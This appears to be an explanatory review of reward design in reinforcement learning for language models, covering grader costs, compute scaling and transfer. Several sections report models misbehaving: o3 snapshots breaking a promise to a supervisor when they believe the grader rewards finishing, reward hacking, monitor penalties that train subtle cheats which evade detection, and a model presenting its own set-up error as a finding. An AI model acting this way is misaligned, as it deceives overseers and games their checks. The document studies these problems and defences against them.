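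The researchers then applied the method to snapshots from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on style grew during the run, while the influence of users relative to leadership or EU law changed little. A test of honesty gave a more striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

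| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any documents. So believing in a ruthless grader left the model about as honest as usual, while believing in an honest one made it keep its word. The worry is that it might not keep its word if it concluded that nobody was grading its honesty.

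This result has limits. It comes from unfinished versions of an old model, so it doesn't show how much of the tendency safety training would remove. The tests were mostly about coding, where reinforcement learning is intense and graders are easy to imagine. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that something in the documents made the grader more persuasive than the other parties.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* mentions that people often respond to o3's reasoning by saying the model only wanted reward on the task in front of it and was therefore less worrying. The contrastive method can't determine whether this is right, because a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake would show the same gap as one that wants approval to avoid being retrained.

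*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) applied the same method to another model, Olmo 3, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The study was one person's course project, though its code, documents and outputs are public for others to check. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may have changed Olmo's beliefs less effectively. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that every model trained on programmatic rewards ends up like the o3 snapshots.

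The variety of the training tasks could explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that spreading the same amount of compute over more varied environments will make training favour strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward.

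Greater variety in training environments can favor reward-seeking because it weakens the competition from narrower tricks. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 training attempts, split evenly among the environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be rewarded in at most 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, the maximum is 100. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can be rewarded in all 100,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the environments are diverse enough.

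If the prediction is right, it undermines the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal, which is to vary its training so that pursuing that goal no longer earns high rewards. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses each new grader's criteria will keep earning high rewards. The Olmo result would fit the prediction if Olmo's training was less varied than o3's, but comparing one model before and after training can't test that.

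### Closing loopholes

The most direct fix is a better grader. Each of EleutherAI's problems comes with one secure grader as well as the flawed ones, so researchers can spot a hack when a flawed grader disagrees with the secure one. A developer can also keep the tests where the agent can't read or change them, grade the finished code on a separate machine, and delete later versions of a repository. For the spreadsheet, the grader could change an invoice after the agent finishes and check that the total updates.

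Each of these measures blocks a way of cheating that somebody has already thought of. Some ways can't be blocked from inside the environment. If a model remembers a published fix from its earlier training, as in Compagna's tests, the developer needs a new task. Where agents share a record of their work, others can copy a cheat even after it has been rejected. Vaid's results suggest removing it from the record as well.

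### Penalising what a monitor catches

Developers can also have a monitor read each attempt and take away reward for cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* how this can backfire. The penalty applies only to cheating the monitor detects, so training favours the kinds it misses.

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and both kinds of cheating always pass the tests. A pass earns 1, and an attempt that the monitor flags gets −1 instead:

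| Behaviour | Flagged by the monitor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0% | 0.4 |
| Obvious cheat | 90% | −0.8 |
| Subtle cheat | 10% | 0.8 |

Training will replace obvious cheating with subtle cheating. The monitor will flag a smaller share of attempts, so the developer may think the problem is going away. Subtle cheating would stop being the best strategy if the penalty for a flag were more than 5 points. But if the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, a larger penalty lowers the average reward for honest attempts and subtle cheats equally, so no penalty is big enough to make honesty the better strategy. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them doesn't solve the problem either, because the policy still learns from the subtle cheats that remain.

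### Confining the lesson to removable parameters

Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which attaches a set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to the policy. When the monitor flags an attempt, the attempt keeps its reward, but the resulting update can change only the adapter. After training, the developer removes the adapter and, with it, much of what the policy learned about cheating.

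Since a flag doesn't lower the reward, the policy isn't rewarded for hiding its cheating from the monitor. Removing the adapter could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, probably because obvious and subtle cheats have a lot in common. Once the adapter has learned to cheat, training the remaining parameters to cheat too adds less reward.

The full paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), reports experiments on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in environments where penalties had taught models to cheat undetected. Removing the adapter reduced or stopped the cheating, and the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks. In a larger test, Qwen3-32B learned by imitating a frontier model's recorded attempts, some of which contained cheating, without learning to cheat. This doesn't show that GRAFT works when a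 model of that size discovers its own cheats through reinforcement learning.

Hu and colleagues say their experiments are limited to small models and simple monitors. A stronger policy might find cheats that have little in common with the ones a monitor flags, and the adapter might not absorb them. An attempt can also contain both a real repair and a cheat, so removing the adapter may discard something useful. GRAFT also doesn't address insecure code that passes its tests without cheating, because the monitor has nothing to flag. Only a grader that checks for security would lower that code's reward.

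## Is building a reliable reward harder than scaling compute?

A developer who wants an agent to write secure code has to build a grader for it, but can train the same agent for twice as long just by renting more chips. People who say the grader is harder to get could mean that it costs more, has less predictable results, takes longer, or depends on people who are hard to find. The claim could be true in only some of these senses.

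### How predictable are the gains from compute?

When a program can check the answers, researchers can forecast quite well what more training will achieve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study this. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, and they tested it regularly on 1,000 others that they had held back. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

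success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The paper's best recipe had a ceiling of 61% and a B of about 2. With an invented starting rate of 25% and an invented M of 4,000 GPU-hours, a model would reach 54% after 8,000 GPU-hours, 59% after 16,000 and 60% after 32,000.

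In their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested that the ceiling estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.02. A developer can therefore judge whether a run is worth finishing long before paying for all of it.

The curve also shows when more compute stops being worth buying. Raising the ceiling takes other changes. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer responses also raised it, and a larger model using a sixth of the training compute beat the small one. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. So scaling compute also takes skill, but engineers can see from the curve whether they have succeeded.

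Khatri and colleagues use a program to mark answers. If they used a learned reward model instead, their curve would forecast the proxy score, not true quality. They leave AI verifiers and agents' longer tasks to future work. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and found that, even with checkable answers, the reliability of the forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

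Predictable gains can also require a great deal of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares using more compute for reinforcement learning with using more compute when the finished model answers a question. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, using 100 times as much compute to answer raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in compute for answering takes a 10,000-fold increase in compute for training.

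That figure is rounded up. At the rate in the o1 chart, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much training. A later chart that includes o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training, which implies about 7,400 times as much for the same gain. The rule is rough because both training charts come from one company and one competition, but both estimates are far above 100 times.

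Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of earlier training, using ten times as much raises the total cost by about 9%. Once it costs as much as the earlier training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before cheap scaling ended.

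Models have become much better at mathematics since then, but this doesn't refute the estimate. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to investments in pretraining and alignment as well as reinforcement learning, and Ord's slope describes the methods of 2024 and 2025. Better training methods can produce a new curve with a higher ceiling.

### What does a good training task cost?

Reward designers have no forecasting tool as good as this. The square-root-of-log law relates quality to the number of comparisons, but designers can't use it to predict how a policy will exploit the reward or how long fixing the reward will take.

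The best public account of how companies buy rewards comes from Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build RL environments for them. In this market, a task is a prompt plus a grader. These are the prices they report, from around the start of 2026:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
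| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |

A cloned application can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 clone used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. A developer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

Barber and Denain heard consistently that robustness to reward hacking comes first. One researcher called it the minimum, and a founder said it takes many rounds of checking and repair. Quality control is the biggest difficulty in expanding. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work is hard, but finding them isn't especially hard. Developers also have to make sure contractors aren't using a language model to do the work.

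A task also has to be the right difficulty. Several people wanted the policy to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, so that not every attempt in a group fails. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 28% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 73% of the time. If the policy never succeeds, the task may be too hard or broken, and somebody has to find out which by solving it without seeing the answer.

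One person suggested discarding a task once the policy succeeds about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve. A developer can reuse its chips to train the next model, but needs a steady supply of harder tasks.

Some of these people sell environments and benefit if buyers believe good ones are hard to make. But researchers at the companies that buy environments described the same problems.

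### Mechanize's calculation

How much should a developer be willing to pay for a task? Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the compute that training will spend on it:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

They reported that an attempt at a leading-edge task used about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and they expected five times as many a year later. They treated the $15 that xAI charged customers for Grok 4 output as the cost of the compute, because xAI could have sold that compute instead. Developers reuse a task in several experiments and training runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400.

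The result is sensitive to these inputs. Erdil and colleagues attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1-Zero. The price to customers also includes xAI's profit margin, and it measures the cost of training only if xAI would otherwise have sold all that computing time. The last row below assumes, as a guess, that the compute really costs a third of the price:

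| Change to the calculation | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt, as in 2025 | $96 | $480 |
| 16 attempts | $120 | $600 |
| 16 attempts, at a third of the price | $40 | $200 |

The calculation also assumes that each task is used only once per run, which has the opposite effect. Khatri and colleagues went through their problems repeatedly, and four passes would cancel out the reduction from 64 attempts to 16.

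Erdil and colleagues argue that tasks and compute are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. They compare using $2,400 of compute on a $100 task to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. The argument is sound but incomplete, because how much to spend on tasks depends on how much they affect the result.

Suppose the value of training is (task spending)^a × (compute spending)^(1 − a), and a developer has $2,500 per task. If a is 0.5, the best split is $1,250 each, and spending only $100 on the task gives up 61% of the achievable value. If a is 0.1, the best split is $250 on the task and $2,250 on compute, and spending only $100 on the task gives up about 3%. Tasks and compute are complements in both cases, but spending equally on them is best only when a is 0.5. Erdil and colleagues don't measure a. The Skywork team found that 12 million unfiltered comparisons added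 nothing to a reward model, which suggests that quality can matter a lot, at least for that kind of data.

Mechanize, which published the argument, builds RL environments, and its post ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The company gains if developers decide that cheap tasks are wasteful. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but a commercial interest would be most likely to affect the choice of inputs.

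Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, developers would spend a few thousand dollars per task when training their flagship models. Barber and Denain found a range of $200 to $2,000, mostly below that prediction. They conducted their interviews months before the year was up, so the interviews can't show whether the prediction came true. The interviews do support the direction of the prediction, since demand was growing for elaborate office workflows and longer tasks, while interest in easily made mathematics problems might have been shrinking.

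### Money, time and people

If "harder" means more expensive, building a reliable reward has so far been easier than scaling compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year. The two figures are for different companies, and the $19 billion covers much more than reinforcement learning, but the gap is still large. Having experts grade a run like R1-Zero's would cost $458 million, or 2.4% of OpenAI's projected compute budget.

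However, spending is a poor measure of difficulty if sellers can't produce what buyers want. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could create tasks of the required quality. A developer may then spend little on rewards because good ones are hard to get.

The R1-Zero example shows that time can be a tighter limit than money. Suppose a developer hired 512 experts, one for each response in a training step, and each took 109 minutes to score it, the average in GDPval. A step can't start until the previous step's responses are scored, so 10,400 steps would take about 2.2 years, even with experts working in shifts around the clock. Hiring more experts wouldn't help unless they split the work of scoring each response.

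Automated graders avoid this delay because people do their part in advance, but that part is also slow. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes a method at Mechanize in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes a single failure seen in a leading model. At that pace, 100,000 environments would take 2,000 engineers a year. Meanwhile, Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

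Compute is also easier to move between subjects than a grader is. The same chips can train a model on bookkeeping one day and law the next, but a grader built for bookkeeping can't grade legal memos. Building a grader for a new field takes people who know the field, and often access to software and records that belong to somebody else. Some product companies work with AI developers, as Shopify and Stripe have with OpenAI. Others resist, and Barber and Denain mention that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent.

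Rewards for professional work look harder to scale than compute, judged by speed, predictability and dependence on particular people. That difficulty would matter less if developers needed few such rewards, or if AI could make them.

### Can checkable tasks teach the rest?

A developer wouldn't need a grader for market-entry memos if training on mathematics and code also improved a model's memos. There is some reason to hope it would, because reasoning is useful in most jobs. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that models trained on many kinds of verifiable task spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning.

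To test how far the benefits of training on mathematics spread, Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics, coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities. Both improved at mathematics. On many of the other tests, one model got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not all of its other abilities.

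To explain this, Cheng and colleagues divide problem-solving into two stages, choosing an approach and carrying it out. Training on one set of problems changes which approaches a model prefers on problems that look similar. In the idealised limit of their theory, the model keeps only the approaches that training supported most and chooses among them in the same relative proportions as before.

Suppose a model's first step on the cargo-bike memo is to calculate 60% of the time, search for sources 30% of the time, and ask about the client's circumstances 10% of the time. If training favoured only calculation, the model will always calculate first. If training favoured calculation and searching equally, it will calculate first two-thirds of the time and search first one-third. In both cases it stops asking about the client, so a memo that depends on knowing about the bank's ban on long leases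 would get worse, even though the model had become better at calculation.

Real models change less than this. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after Qwen's mathematics training. About 13% of the trained model's responses used an approach that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these may have been new, and others may have been too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

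The same mechanism can make rare successes more common. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that wasn't in the training, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. In mathematics, though, the trained models usually did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts. Training can transfer to new tasks, but a developer can't count on that in a particular field without testing for it, and testing requires a reliable grader for that field.

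Reed is more pessimistic and argues that models mostly get good at what they practise. Text about a job is usually advice or commentary rather than a record of someone doing it, so Reed compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. Reed doesn't think simulations can provide the missing practice, because the value of much work depends on how customers and competitors respond, which nobody knows in advance. Reed therefore expects that an AI developer relying on its own tests will see its scores rise without matching progress in the real world.

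As evidence, Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code submissions that automated graders accept on a popular programming benchmark. This finding supports the point about graders better than the point about transfer. Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess and warns that the essay makes bombastic claims.

More recent results from a video game are evidence for transfer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months leading models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. The game is almost ten years old, so the models had probably read a lot about it. Epoch's researchers therefore also tested a sequel released in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the hardest setting, compared with about 95% for skilled people. The models could evidently apply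 some skills to a game they knew much less about. But a game has clear rules and a clear winner, so this isn't evidence about transfer to work that lacks these.

### Can AI build the graders?

AI could reduce the need for scarce experts by writing tasks, rubrics and tests, and by looking for loopholes in them. Some of this already works. Gunjal and colleagues found that medical rubrics written by a model worked about as well as physicians' rubrics when the model had a reference answer.

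Models are also getting better at testing software. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu asked agents to write a program for a compression format from its specification and to test it with various techniques. One was fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see what breaks. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly produced worthless random inputs that ran the same parts of the code. GPT-6 Astra designed inputs that reached different parts and found real bugs. At medium effort, Sol's programs were fully correct about 63% of the time and Astra's more than 99% of the time. Astra did so well with almost any technique that Luu couldn't tell whether better testing was the reason.

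*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 936 research agents shared and reviewed one another's studies over twelve weeks. The agents reliably checked results when they could run the code. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Agents like these could audit a coding environment by trying to break its tests, which is the repetitive checking that founders find hard to scale.

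A market-entry memo has no code to run, so an auditor has to rely largely on judgement. Hong reports that when Epoch AI tested models on its own work, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI auditor with that preference would approve a grader that shared it.

Automation can also worsen the quality problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many cloned websites are useless because their makers had AI write the code and left it full of bugs. For now, AI seems likely to save the most labour in building graders for work that programs can already largely check.

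### Mathematics and office work in 2026

If reliable rewards are the main limit, AI should be improving fastest at work that is easy to score. Results from late 2026 appear to fit this well. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Around the same time, Epoch AI tested leading models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of staff.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of that test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

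The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A program could confirm that the experiment ran and that the percentages were correct, but only a grader who understood the research question would notice that the main finding came from a mistake in the set-up. One would expect this kind of error from training that rewards only what a program can check.

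The comparison with FrontierMath exaggerates the gap, however. A FrontierMath score is the share of problems solved, while an Epoch task counts as a success only if the work meets every criterion. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each one 97.6% of the time, independently, it would still fail 38% of such tasks. Excluding tasks that AI can already do also lowers the measured success rate. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

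Besides the difficulty of scoring, a lack of money in a field could also hold models back. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho points out that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writers with a median of roughly $70,000. The total payroll for software is therefore about nine times as large, so a developer would put more effort into code than prose even if both were equally easy to grade. Ho thinks both factors matter, since writing is also hard to judge, which makes improvement hard to measure.

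One task in Ho's own February test, copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, was easy to check but still too hard for the AI agents. Anyone can see whether the footnotes are in the right place, but ChatGPT's agent invented them, and Claude's struggled even to copy the text. The agents had trouble operating a computer through its screen, and models have since improved at this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

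Originality is another possible limit. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique that worked as well as one from a recent paper the agents hadn't seen. Success was measurable, and the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement. This suggests that a measurable goal isn't enough, but it doesn't fully separate originality from scoring. Each measurement required an expensive experiment, and the task didn't meet the fast-checking condition of verifier's law.

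Progress is uneven even where programs can grade nearly everything. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, while Fable 5.1 leads on Epoch's software index, 167 to 164. The two companies evidently had different strengths or priorities, and neither index measures how hard the graders were to build.

Some results on office work also look much better than Epoch's. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take a professional several hours, and the best model listed, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%. Mercor sells training data and environments to AI developers, so it has a financial interest in how people see this kind of work. The APEX tasks may also be more clearly defined than Epoch's, which would fit the pattern Hong and colleagues found.

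GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's overall index of benchmarks, but Hong reports that in Epoch's November round Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. Something other than benchmark ability must account for the difference. Possible explanations include better rewards for professional work, different pretraining data and more practice with office software. Separating these would require training copies of one model with the same compute but different graders, then having professionals judge their work.
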